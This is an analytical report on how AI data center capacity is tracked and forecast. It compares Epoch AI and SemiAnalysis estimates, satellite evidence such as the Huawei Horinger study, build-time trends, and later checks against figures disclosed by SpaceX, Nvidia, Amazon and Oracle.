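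The same site name can therefore cover different areas in different databases. SemiAnalysis' Omaha cluster includes Council Bluffs, across the state line in Iowa. Epoch AI's Google Omaha entry is much narrower, with 237 MW of IT power in September 2026. The broader grouping is more useful for estimating how large a training run Google could spread over several campuses, and the narrower one for estimating what it could do at a single location.

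Whether a site has reached 1 GW also depends on the measure of power. Epoch AI's dates for reaching 1 GW referred to facility power, while SemiAnalysis usually uses IT power. Abilene, for example, has 824 MW of IT power and over 1.1 GW of facility power.

Rankings can also change quickly within one database. In early November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle above Colossus 2 by IT power. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and about 1.48 million H100e, which put Colossus 2 first by both power and computing capacity.

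### Selection bias

Epoch AI's database is missing about half of the world's capacity. It is much more likely to include a large, publicized campus than a small one that nobody has written about, because its analysts find many sites through news reports and company announcements. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

This bias hardly matters for identifying the largest American site, since a gigawatt campus is hard to miss. It matters much more for estimating the average size of a data center or one company's share of the total. Five states, led by Texas with 15 sites, account for 37 of the 99 entries. In comparisons between countries, foreign sites will look smaller on average, partly because Epoch AI applies a lower size threshold abroad.

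Epoch AI also removed the names of Chinese systems from the older GPU cluster dataset and rounded their figures to one significant digit. It did this after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese organizations less open, to protect its sources and give owners less reason to remove information. It shares the full data only with some trusted researchers, on request.

Rounding can greatly distort the size of a single system. A cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000, and one of 16,000 as 20,000, so the second would seem twice as large as the first. Without names or links, outsiders also can't check whether two entries describe the same cluster. The data center database, by contrast, identifies Chinese sites openly. This poses less risk to its evidence because hiding a campus from a satellite is harder for an owner than deleting a web page.

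### Datasets that feed each other

When a company doesn't disclose its chips, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of chip ownership. For example, it assumes that a Google site opening in early 2026 has a mix of TPU v6e and v7 chips. The ownership estimates in turn rely partly on analysis of data centers. Epoch AI bases its estimates for xAI on the Colossus sites and its estimates for Amazon partly on Amazon's buildings.

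To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates a site's chips. Anyone comparing the finished datasets can still reason in a circle. For example, xAI's total in the ownership data was derived from the capacity of its data centers, so a match between the two doesn't confirm either figure. Similarly, a forecaster can't check the world total by dividing the capacity of the listed sites by the coverage percentage, because that percentage was calculated from the chip sales estimate and the division just returns the same estimate.

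Other trackers reuse Epoch AI's data. UnGovr lists Epoch AI's data center and GPU cluster databases as the baseline for a public data center tracker, to which it adds government records. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of data center growth, takes all its figures from Epoch AI and interpolates between dated observations. If all three sources agree on a site's capacity, they may be repeating a single estimate.

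### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. The study shows how much researchers can learn with this method about a site in China, where permits and earnings calls like those in the US are less available.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents. Workers began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Two of the zones later had enough cooling for AI chips, but the third did not, so the estimate excludes it.

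The analysts mainly used the cooling towers to tell which buildings were running. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a tower's spinning fan can leave colored streaks in an image.

| Building | Main evidence | Operational | Site's IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colored streaks on fans, later water vapor above the towers | June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 | Colored streaks, parked cars | May 2026 | 87 MW |
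| 5 | Colored streaks, finished structure | August 2026 | 170 MW |
| 2 | Local government notice of completion, plus three months to install servers | December 2026 (estimate) | 216 MW |
| 6 | Construction times of similar buildings | February 2028 (estimate) | 351 MW |

In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but there was no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI waited until May to count it. Epoch AI also left a possible second phase of up to 50 buildings out of the projection because only one report mentioned it.

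The chip count has weaker support than the construction dates. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses its own Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that about 76% of the racks are occupied. The 76% is a reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

Even with every rack full, Horinger would have about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI had also put Horinger at 7%, but the later increase at Colossus 2 reduces that figure to about 5.5%. Colossus 2 has about 7.3 times as much IT power and, by these estimates, gets about 2.5 times as much computing capacity from each megawatt.

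But one campus isn't enough to measure the gap between two countries, and Horinger isn't the largest Chinese site in the database. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia with 221 MW and 123,000 H100e, and projects 388,000 H100e there by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI originally listed the data center company VNET as the owner of the chips, but has since changed the entry to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and marked it "speculative".

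## Forecasts from sites under construction

Large data centers take long enough to build that many of those opening in the next two years already show up in satellite images. Epoch AI believes its database includes most of the sites that will hold the record for computing capacity through 2028. For later years, forecasters have to rely on companies' plans or extend past trends.

### Forecasting one site

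An analyst first has to decide whether the site is likely to be finished. Epoch AI generally waits until construction has started. SemiAnalysis looks for at least two of three things: secured land, a source of power and approved permits. The forecast then needs a date and a capacity:

Opening date = date of current stage + typical time for remaining stages

Computing capacity = planned IT power × expected H100e per MW

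Suppose workers finish the roof of a 200 MW building on March 1, 2027. With Epoch AI's default of 150 days for the fit-out, the building would open around July 29. If the owner installed GB200s, at 1,211 H100e per MW, the building would have about 242,000 H100e.

The type of chip is often the least certain part of the forecast, because a site that opens in two years may use chips that aren't on sale yet. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 3.7 million H100e at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana by the start of 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the campus's planned IT power as 1,632 MW. These figures imply about 2,270 H100e per MW, nearly twice the current ratio at Colossus 2. With the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, Hyperion would have 1.9 million H100e.

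For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity figure to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its date to be within three months. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. At a factor of 1.5, the 242,000 H100e in the example could be between 161,000 and 363,000. Projections are less certain than estimates for working sites, and Epoch AI thinks new data centers are more likely to open late than early.

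### Build times to one gigawatt

When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it found that large US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. A company that broke ground in December 2026 could therefore reach 1 GW any time from late 2027 to mid-2030.

No site had reached 1 GW when Epoch AI published the range, so the end date of each build was a forecast. The dates are also approximate because the evidence comes in snapshots. Epoch AI notes that by the time a new image or filing shows that a site has passed 1 GW, the site could already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW.

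xAI could open Colossus 1 quickly partly because it ran the site mostly on gas turbines at first, as Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* (2025) describes, instead of waiting for the utility. xAI also put the chips in an existing warehouse. Most developers need much longer, especially counting the work before construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article, write that it can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering the data center.

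A two-year forecast can miss a site that doesn't exist yet, because builders like xAI work so quickly. Colossus 2 was at the start of construction in February 2025, and by June 2026 Epoch AI expected it to hold the world record that July.

### Growth of the largest sites

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | Since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
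| IT power of the largest data center | Since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Computing performance of leading clusters | 2019 to early 2025 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Power of leading clusters | 2019 to 2025 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |

Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. The first two growth rates imply that capacity per megawatt rises about 1.4-fold a year (3.3 / 2.3). This agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year.

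The older 9-month figure comes from Pilz and colleagues, who found that the number of chips in leading clusters and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. The evidence that growth has sped up since then is thin. The 7-month figure is based on only about ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, a range that includes the older rate. The 7-month figure also covers data centers, while the 9-month figure covers clusters.

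### A possible pause in the record

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that no data center would have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The table compares the capacity of its projected record-holders with the capacity the 3.3-fold trend would predict for the same dates.

| Site | Projected date | Projected capacity | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 million H100e | 0.9 million |
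| Goodnight, Texas | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 4.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 4.6 million |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 5.3 million |

Epoch AI described the last two sites as a return to the trend, but even Hyperion would be about 30% below it.

Epoch AI's projection was worded the same way in mid-November, but at the end of the month it listed Colossus 2 at 1.48 million H100e, a third more than it projected in June and close to the trend value of about 1.45 million for that date. The next largest site, Stargate Abilene, had 1.02 million. So far no other site has overtaken Colossus 2, as Epoch AI projected, but the record has kept rising because Colossus 2 itself has grown.

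Colossus 2 could raise the record further before another site takes it. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, or about 1.8 million H100e with the current mix of chips. Goodnight, at 2.0 million, would then be only slightly larger, so Cedar Rapids would be the first site to clearly exceed Colossus 2. Cedar Rapids may also be late. The June data projected that it would reach 990,000 H100e by November 15, but two weeks after that date it was not among the five largest sites.

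A pause in the record for the largest site would have little effect on the world's total capacity, because companies can keep building smaller sites. In the June projections, the sites other than Colossus 2 add about 5 million H100e between July 2026 and July 2027, about as much as all the sites in the database had in operation at the end of March.

It would matter more for the largest training run a developer could do in one place. Developers might get around the limit by connecting several campuses, but Epoch AI says this is uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only at smaller scales.

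### Why schedules slip

Electrical equipment is a common cause of delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of over a year for most critical equipment, and three to five years for one small part that large transformers need. Grid connections can take seven to ten years in some metropolitan areas. The largest companies reduce the risk of delay by ordering equipment well before construction and by generating their own power, which smaller developers find harder to afford.

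Installing cooling and electrical systems can also take longer than building the shell. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of the year for Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. Some suppliers were late, and installation took much longer than putting up the walls. In September a DataOne executive said the first 50 MW building was nearly finished, but satellite images showed only enough chillers for 25 MW. In mid-December the site still had only about 25 MW running, so counting the chillers would have given a better forecast than relying on the executive's statement.

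A change in chip design can force a developer to redesign the building. Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, including at a campus in Denton, Texas. It pushed back the schedule, citing permit problems, changes to the design of Nvidia's GB200 and bad weather. In Epoch AI's data, the Denton site had 40,000 H100e at the end of 2025, compared with 250,000 projected for the following June.

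Local opposition can stop a project that already has funding and a tenant. CBRE, a real estate firm, considers this opposition a constraint "on par with power procurement", according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Many US states have proposed moratoriums on new data centers, although Knuhtsen and colleagues found that these mostly affect places where companies had few serious plans.

The Stargate campus in New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter, ran into several of these problems at once. Its developers wanted to power it with two groups of gas turbines, each just below the pollution limit that triggers stricter rules. State regulators doubted that the turbines would stay under the limit, and more than 7,000 public comments followed. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas. The state had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land,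 and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route.

Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis had moved its forecast for first power to 2029. In October, The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reported that Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, which can protect a company financially when events outside its control keep it from meeting a contract. Epoch AI's November ranking still showed the campus reaching 1,750 MW in 2028. The SemiAnalysis date seems more realistic unless Oracle finds another source of power. An analyst looking only at satellite images would see the buildings progress and could easily miss the pipeline problem.

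Financing problems can change who uses a site without stopping construction. OpenAI and Oracle dropped their plan to expand the Abilene campus after disagreements over financing and repeated changes to OpenAI's demand forecasts, according to Sightline Climate's *OpenAI's Texas pullback, $32bn to privatize AES* (2026). By June, Epoch AI listed Microsoft as the user of the expansion and projected 1.5 million H100e there by November 2027, so it would have been a mistake to count the canceled deal as lost capacity. Epoch AI also concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth.

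### The claim that half of 2026 capacity would be late

In spring 2026, news outlets reported that half of the data center capacity planned for the year would be delayed or canceled. The figure comes from a study by Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, which tracked 777 large data centers that developers had announced since 2024. Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, presents the main numbers:

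| Capacity due in 2026, worldwide | |
|---|---|
| Total, in about 140 projects | at least 16 GW |
| Under construction in February | about 5 GW |
| Announced, with no visible construction | about 11 GW |
| Sightline's forecast of the share delayed | 30% to 50% |

The 30% to 50% figure is a prediction rather than a count of projects already late, and it is based partly on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity was late. It mostly concerns delays, not cancellations. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

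Sightline also predicted less delay than its construction figures alone would suggest. If every project without visible construction failed to open that year, 69% of the capacity would be late. Sightline's range implies that 8 to 11 GW would open on time, although it found only 5 GW under construction. It must have expected some projects to be built unusually fast or thought it had missed some construction.

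Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the popular version to an April 1 Bloomberg article that used Sightline's data for the United States. Within days, other outlets wrote that half of the data centers were canceled. In June, Sightline renamed itself Currence, which Zou and Taylor announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby! #300*. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the February numbers to a recent Currence report, so a reader could easily mistake them for a second study.

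SemiAnalysis disputes Sightline's numbers, arguing that Sightline mostly tracks publicized projects, many of which are from inexperienced developers and were never likely to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis counts more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. The comparison is imperfect because Sightline's 5 GW covers only projects due in 2026, while some of the hyperscalers' construction may be for later years. SemiAnalysis also notes that its forecast for hyperscalers' own North American data centers at the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months. A stable forecast can still be wrong, but SemiAnalysis's criticism of taking announcements at face value is convincing.

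Even if Sightline was right, 2026 would be a year of growth. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, so 8 GW would be an increase of about a third. CBRE (2026) found that construction in the eight main North American markets rose 24.8% in the first half of the year, to 7,481 MW.

Other similar-sounding estimates cover a much wider group of projects. Currence expects that about half of all announced US capacity will never be built. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW and use only a quarter of the planned power. These rates are too pessimistic for a site that already has roofs and cooling equipment.

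### Forecasting from chip production

A forecast can also start from chips instead of buildings. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027, ten times the March 2025 total. It was written for AI 2027, a scenario about the rapid development of advanced AI.

Dean expected the efficiency of the average chip to improve 1.35-fold a year and production, measured by chip area, to grow 1.65-fold. Together, these would increase computing power about 2.2-fold a year. The production rate depends on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which he considered the main bottlenecks. He assumed that manufacturers would double the output of both each year but lose some of the gain because newer chips are harder to make.

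| End of year | Dean's forecast | Estimate from chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | over 45 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 108 million |

The last column uses Epoch AI's sales estimate for 2025 and assumes that annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold. Dean defines an H100e almost exactly as Epoch AI does, so the figures are comparable. His forecast has been slightly low so far, but the memory shortage could slow growth in 2027.

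Construction data alone gives a much lower figure. Epoch AI's June projections add up to about 27 million H100e on January 1, 2028. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 26% of the world's capacity. If it covered the same share of future capacity, the world total would be about 105 million. That total's agreement with Dean is weak evidence, because the coverage figure comes from chip sales and could change.

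The construction total also depends heavily on a few dates. About 11 million of the 27 million H100e is due between October 1, 2027, and January 1, 2028, so a three-month delay at those sites would reduce the total to about 16 million. Four of the projects are dated January 1, 2028, which looks more like a rounded guess than a measured schedule.

The two methods can disagree because chip production and data-center construction are separate limits. If manufacturers produce 100 million H100e but developers finish too few data centers, some chips will sit unused. Dean estimated that AI data centers would need 62 GW in 2027. That may be too low, since his 2025 forecast assumed less power per H100e than Epoch AI's estimate did. He expected 18 million H100e to need 15 GW, while Epoch AI estimated about 20 GW for 15 million.

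### Extending the power trend to 2030

Pilz and colleagues also extrapolated the growth of the largest clusters to 2030. In their projection, as quoted by Human Progress, the largest cluster would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars if power needs kept doubling every year. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* puts Colossus at 280 MW in 2025, and five doublings give 8.96 GW, close to the projected 9 GW.

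Sites under construction are consistent with this trend until 2028. Extending the trend gives about 2.7 GW in mid-2028, when Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power. The faster 10-month doubling in recent record sites looks harder to sustain because it would require more than 4 GW of IT power by then.

The forecast still requires the largest site to more than triple in size from 2028 to 2030. No site in Epoch AI's November ranking has a planned capacity close to 9 GW. But a company might not need to start building a site that large until 2027 or 2028, so the lack of one in satellite images today is only weak evidence against the forecast.

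## How estimates compare with figures confirmed later

In 2026, companies disclosed much more about their computing capacity, so outsiders can now check some of the trackers' earlier estimates. A test is fair only if the tracker published its estimate before the confirmed figure came out, both describe the same quantity on the same date, and the estimate didn't depend on the source of the confirmed figure.

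Few comparisons meet all three conditions. Trackers often revise their databases after a company discloses something, and the resulting match isn't evidence that the original method worked. Agreement between two estimates doesn't confirm them either. Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 differ by only 6%, but both could be wrong.

### Musk's gigawatt claim

In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was a gigawatt cluster. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI saw only about 350 MW of cooling capacity there and expected the site to reach 1 GW by May. Outsiders couldn't settle the disagreement until SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, published its prospectus in May.

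SpaceX's prospectus reports "nameplate compute draw", the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the "all-in" power each one draws. This figure excludes cooling and electrical losses and includes chips that are not running. In the original filing, SpaceX reported a total of 0.8 GW at the end of 2025 and 1 GW on March 31, 2026. The *S-1/A*, an amended version, attributes about 1.0 GW to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together.

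SpaceX doesn't give a separate total for Colossus 2, but it can be worked out by subtracting Colossus 1. The filing puts an H100's all-in power at 1.3 kW. It also describes a cluster of about 110,000 GB200s that draws about 210 MW, or 1.91 kW per chip. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s:

Colossus 1 = 200,000 × 1.3 kW + 30,000 × 1.91 kW ≈ 317 MW

Colossus 2 on March 31 = 1,000 MW − 317 MW ≈ 680 MW

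SpaceX rounds its totals to the nearest 100 MW, so the true figure for Colossus 2 could be from about 630 to 730 MW. The same subtraction gives about 480 MW for the end of 2025.

Musk's claim was about twice the capacity that SpaceX's figures imply for the site at the start of January. It was too high even as a measure of facility power, since 480 MW of nameplate capacity would need about 660 to 770 MW with switches, cooling and other overheads included. The claim is accurate only if it covered both sites and counted their cooling. The prospectus nevertheless describes SpaceX as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster".

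Epoch AI was right that Colossus 2 was far short of a gigawatt, but its cooling figure looks low as a measure of the chips on site. Cooling of 350 MW would support about 290 MW of servers, or 60% of the 480 MW implied by the filing. Epoch AI published its figure first, without access to the filing, so this is a reasonably independent test. However, cooling limits only how many chips can run, and some installed racks may not have had cooling yet. Air-cooled equipment also removes more heat in cold weather, so the site may have been able to run more chips in January than its rated cooling suggests.

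### Epoch AI's later record for Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* now gives a dated history of the site. It is based partly on the prospectus, which describes clusters of 210 MW and 220 MW followed by an expansion of over 400 MW. Epoch AI matched these clusters to the cooling equipment and turbines visible in images. The table converts Epoch AI's IT power figures to the prospectus's measure by dividing by 1.14, which removes the overhead for switches and other equipment.

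| Date | SpaceX's total | Implied for Colossus 2 | Epoch AI's record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 0.8 GW | 480 MW | 210 MW | 0.44 |
| March 31, 2026 | 1.0 GW | 680 MW | 430 MW (April 6) | 0.63 |
| June 30, 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1,080 MW | 830 MW (June 15) | 0.77 |

The March comparison makes Epoch AI's estimate look closer than it was, because it uses an entry from April. On March 31, Epoch AI's latest entry was still equivalent to 210 MW, less than a third of the figure implied by the filing. There would still be a gap if SpaceX's measure already included switches and similar equipment. The filing would then imply about 660 MW of IT power at Colossus 2, compared with 490 MW in Epoch AI's April entry.

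The more likely explanation is timing. Colossus 1 and the first two clusters at Colossus 2 add up to about 747 MW, just below the 750 MW that would round to 0.8 GW. SpaceX had therefore probably installed most or all of the second cluster by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI dates it to April 2026.

The March total is harder to explain because it exceeds those clusters by about 250 MW. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* describes the next 220,000 GB300s in the filing as planned rather than installed. SpaceX may have installed some of them by the end of March, or it may be counting chips at other sites.

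The timing also affects the estimate of SpaceXAI's computing capacity. Epoch AI put it at 635,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and wrote that SpaceX had not reported a power figure for that date, although the prospectus does contain one. Counting the whole second cluster would raise the estimate to about 890,000 H100e, above the 787,000 upper bound of Epoch AI's 90% interval. Teslarati's report on an xAI funding round repeated the company's claim that the two sites had more than one million H100e. The clusters described in the filing, plus all of Colossus 1, add up to about 830,000.

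SpaceX is likely to count chips earlier in its reports than Epoch AI does in its history. These differences don't prove that Epoch AI was wrong about how many chips were running, and someone estimating how large a model xAI could train in January might reasonably prefer the lower figure.

The gap between estimates and reported figures has continued. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives SpaceX's total as 1.7 GW on September 30. In August, Epoch AI had projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1,531 MW of IT power in February 2027. Adding Colossus 1 brings that projection to about 1.66 GW on SpaceX's measure, so SpaceX reported passing the projected level five months early. Some of its total may be in Southaven, Mississippi, where its finance chief said infrastructure was also coming online.

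SpaceX's next year-end report should be a better test, because both sides have already published forecasts. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that the company told investors in August it would exceed 2 GW by the end of the year. In October its finance chief raised that to between 2.5 and 3 GW. Musk's longer-term target will be harder to check. Fortune reported 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, or close to 15 GW with delays, while The Decoder reported that he expected capacity to be closer to 10 GW than 5 GW. These figures may refer to different quantities, and after the January claim, any figure from Musk needs to be defined before it is used in a forecast.

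### Colossus 1

Estimates for Colossus 1 look better, but they are less independent of the company. The Federation of American Scientists considered Epoch AI's range of about 200 to 500 MW consistent with a published expectation of 300 MW. This is only a rough check of plausibility, because many plausible figures would have fit such a wide range. The 300 MW figure was also already public, and it covered only the grid power xAI had requested, not the site's gas turbines.

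A later disclosure matched an estimate more closely. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that the site had about 300 MW and 230,000 GPUs. When Anthropic agreed to rent it in May 2026, the two companies reported more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, according to Quartz (2026). The estimated GPU count was at most 5% higher than the disclosed one.

That estimate came eight months before the confirmation and covered the same site and quantity. But the counts probably came from xAI in both cases. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists a post by Musk as its source for the mix of GPUs. The match shows that xAI's numbers were consistent over time, but not that outsiders could have counted the chips without the company's help.

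SpaceX's power series allows two more checks. It gives 0.3 GW for March 2025, when Epoch AI's record had 200,000 Hopper GPUs at the site. At 1.3 kW each, they would draw 260 MW, which rounds to 0.3 GW. For the second quarter of 2025, SiliconANGLE (2026) and Bavto (2026) both report SpaceX's figure as 0.4 GW. Epoch AI's record still listed only the Hopper GPUs at the end of June, and the 30,000 GB200s it added in July would have raised the total to only about 317 MW. SpaceX may already have been counting the first chips at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI dates to October.

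Colossus 1 also shows how the two measures can diverge. In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its figure from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e because workers had removed some chillers and were adding cooling towers. It restored the higher figure in November. The number of installed chips could have stayed the same throughout.

### Nvidia's shipment totals

Nvidia's disclosures allow a much broader check because they cover chips in many companies' data centers. Epoch AI compared its revenue model with Jensen Huang's October 2025 totals of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (6 million dies), which exclude China.

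| Shipments through October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 |
| Both, by number of GPUs | 6.84 million | 7 million | 0.98 |
| Both, by computing capacity | 10.7 million H100e | 11.6 million H100e | 0.93 |

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference, since 4.3 million would round to 4 million, but it can't explain the Blackwell difference. Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate is equivalent to about 5.1 million dies, which would normally round to 5 million rather than 6 million.

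The model overestimates Hoppers and underestimates Blackwells, which suggests that it assigns too much revenue to Hopper. It divides a known total between the generations, so any revenue wrongly assigned to Hopper is missing from Blackwell. The 300,000 extra Hoppers account for about $7.7 billion at Epoch AI's 2025 price of roughly $25,600 each. At an average Blackwell price of about $39,000, that money would buy around 200,000 Blackwells, less than half of the 460,000 missing from the estimate.

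Prices could account for the rest. After that $7.7 billion was moved, an average Blackwell price of about $36,000 would bring the estimate to 3 million. This is plausible because the model uses the prices of chips in complete rack systems, and Nvidia also sells cheaper standalone versions. Epoch AI may also have overestimated the share of the more expensive B300, or Nvidia may have sold a significant number of B100s, which are cheaper still. But B100s are also slower, so the missing computing capacity would be smaller than the missing chip count suggests.

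Huang put total Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to the same chips, which would mean 5 million of them at that price. Some of the difference could come from servers, software or the cheaper L40 chip. The L40 is unlikely to explain most of it, since one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023.

The errors partly cancel in the total number of GPUs, which is only 2% below Nvidia's. They cancel less in computing capacity, which is about 0.9 million H100e, or 7%, too low, because each missing Blackwell counts for 2.53 H100e and each extra Hopper for only one. That error is small enough for most forecasts of world capacity, but the separate Hopper and Blackwell figures are better for studying how fast companies adopted Blackwell.

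Epoch AI published its sales dataset after Huang had spoken, so neither the Hopper nor the Blackwell comparison is a fully fair test. The Hopper match is especially weak evidence because Epoch AI used his disclosure to adjust its Hopper prices. It doesn't describe a similar adjustment for Blackwell and chose not to force that total to match his. The 15% Blackwell error is therefore the better guide to the method's accuracy when the true figure is unknown.

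### Misses at Amazon and Oracle

Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips was about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed the next month. This is one of the largest misses, and it is also the fairest test of a chip count, because the estimate came before the disclosure and didn't rely on it. The ambiguity in Amazon's disclosure is far too small to explain the difference.

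The error probably came from assumptions about how many chips Amazon had outside its two main sites. A good estimate for a company's largest buildings can therefore still lead to a poor estimate of its total chip count.

A post by Oracle offers a check on one estimate of how much of a site was running. Before the post, Epoch AI first estimated Stargate Abilene's facility power in April 2026 at 0.6 GW. After the post, it halved that estimate.

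At 147 MW of facility power per building, 0.6 GW is about four buildings and 0.3 GW is about two, so Epoch AI had apparently counted two buildings as running too early. The estimate of each building's size was much more accurate. Oracle's later figure of 103 MW of IT power per building is within 2% of the estimate from the planned number of chips, but the developer had already published that figure, so this match is a less independent check than the error in the number of running buildings.

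The estimate for Meta is harder to check because the company's figure was a forecast, not a later count, and it may not have included AMD chips. Epoch AI's model puts the company's Nvidia chips at about 603,000 H100e at the end of 2024, almost exactly the 600,000 that Meta had forecast for its AI chips that year. Adding AMD chips raises the model's total to 829,000, 38% above the forecast if it was meant to include them. The forecast therefore gives some support to the Nvidia estimate but little to the total.

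Outsiders can check only one press report of spending against a later filing, and that report was close. A leak put Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending at $6.8 billion, and the company's prospectus later implied $7.2 billion of compute expense. Both figures ultimately come from Anthropic's accounts, but the leak was accurate enough to use in a capacity estimate.

### Forecasts of the first gigawatt sites

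In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. A year later, company figures are available for only some of the sites.

| Site | Forecast | Later evidence | Basis for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | Probably by June 2026 | Epoch AI's newer estimates |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About March or April 2026 | SpaceX's reported capacity |
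| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026, borderline | Unconfirmed | |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Unconfirmed | |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | After September 10, 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors |

Epoch AI later estimated that New Carlisle had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. At 871 watts of IT power per chip and a peak PUE of 1.2, they would need roughly 730 MW of facility power. The site then gained about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, enough to raise its power to around 1.05 GW. If the chips arrived at a steady rate, the site passed 1 GW late in that period, several months after the forecast. The whole comparison uses Epoch AI's estimates, and Amazon hasn't confirmed the date or the delay.

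SpaceX's figures provide a more independent check at Colossus 2. They imply 680 MW of nameplate capacity at the end of March, which would need about 930 to 1,090 MW of facility power. Assuming steady growth between reports, the site probably crossed 1 GW in March or early April, one or two months later than Epoch AI's November forecast of February. Epoch AI's own record puts the crossing between April 6 and June 15, which fits its January forecast of May better.

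Abilene was further behind. On September 10, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings, which would need about 880 MW at 147 MW each. The campus needed a seventh building to pass 1 GW, so the July forecast was at least six weeks too early. Epoch AI dates both remaining buildings to November 1, which would make the delay at least three months.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published dated power figures for Fayetteville, nor Meta for Prometheus. Newer satellite estimates could show whether Epoch AI had revised its view, but they would rely on many of the same assumptions as the forecasts. The same problem applies to Epoch AI's forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would open in March.

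The three forecasts that can be at least partly checked all seem to have been too early, which is consistent with Epoch AI's general warning about delays. Epoch AI expects its forecasts for record-holding sites to be accurate to within three months 80% of the time. Colossus 2 was probably within that margin, while Abilene was near the limit or outside it. Three sites are far too few to test the 80% figure.

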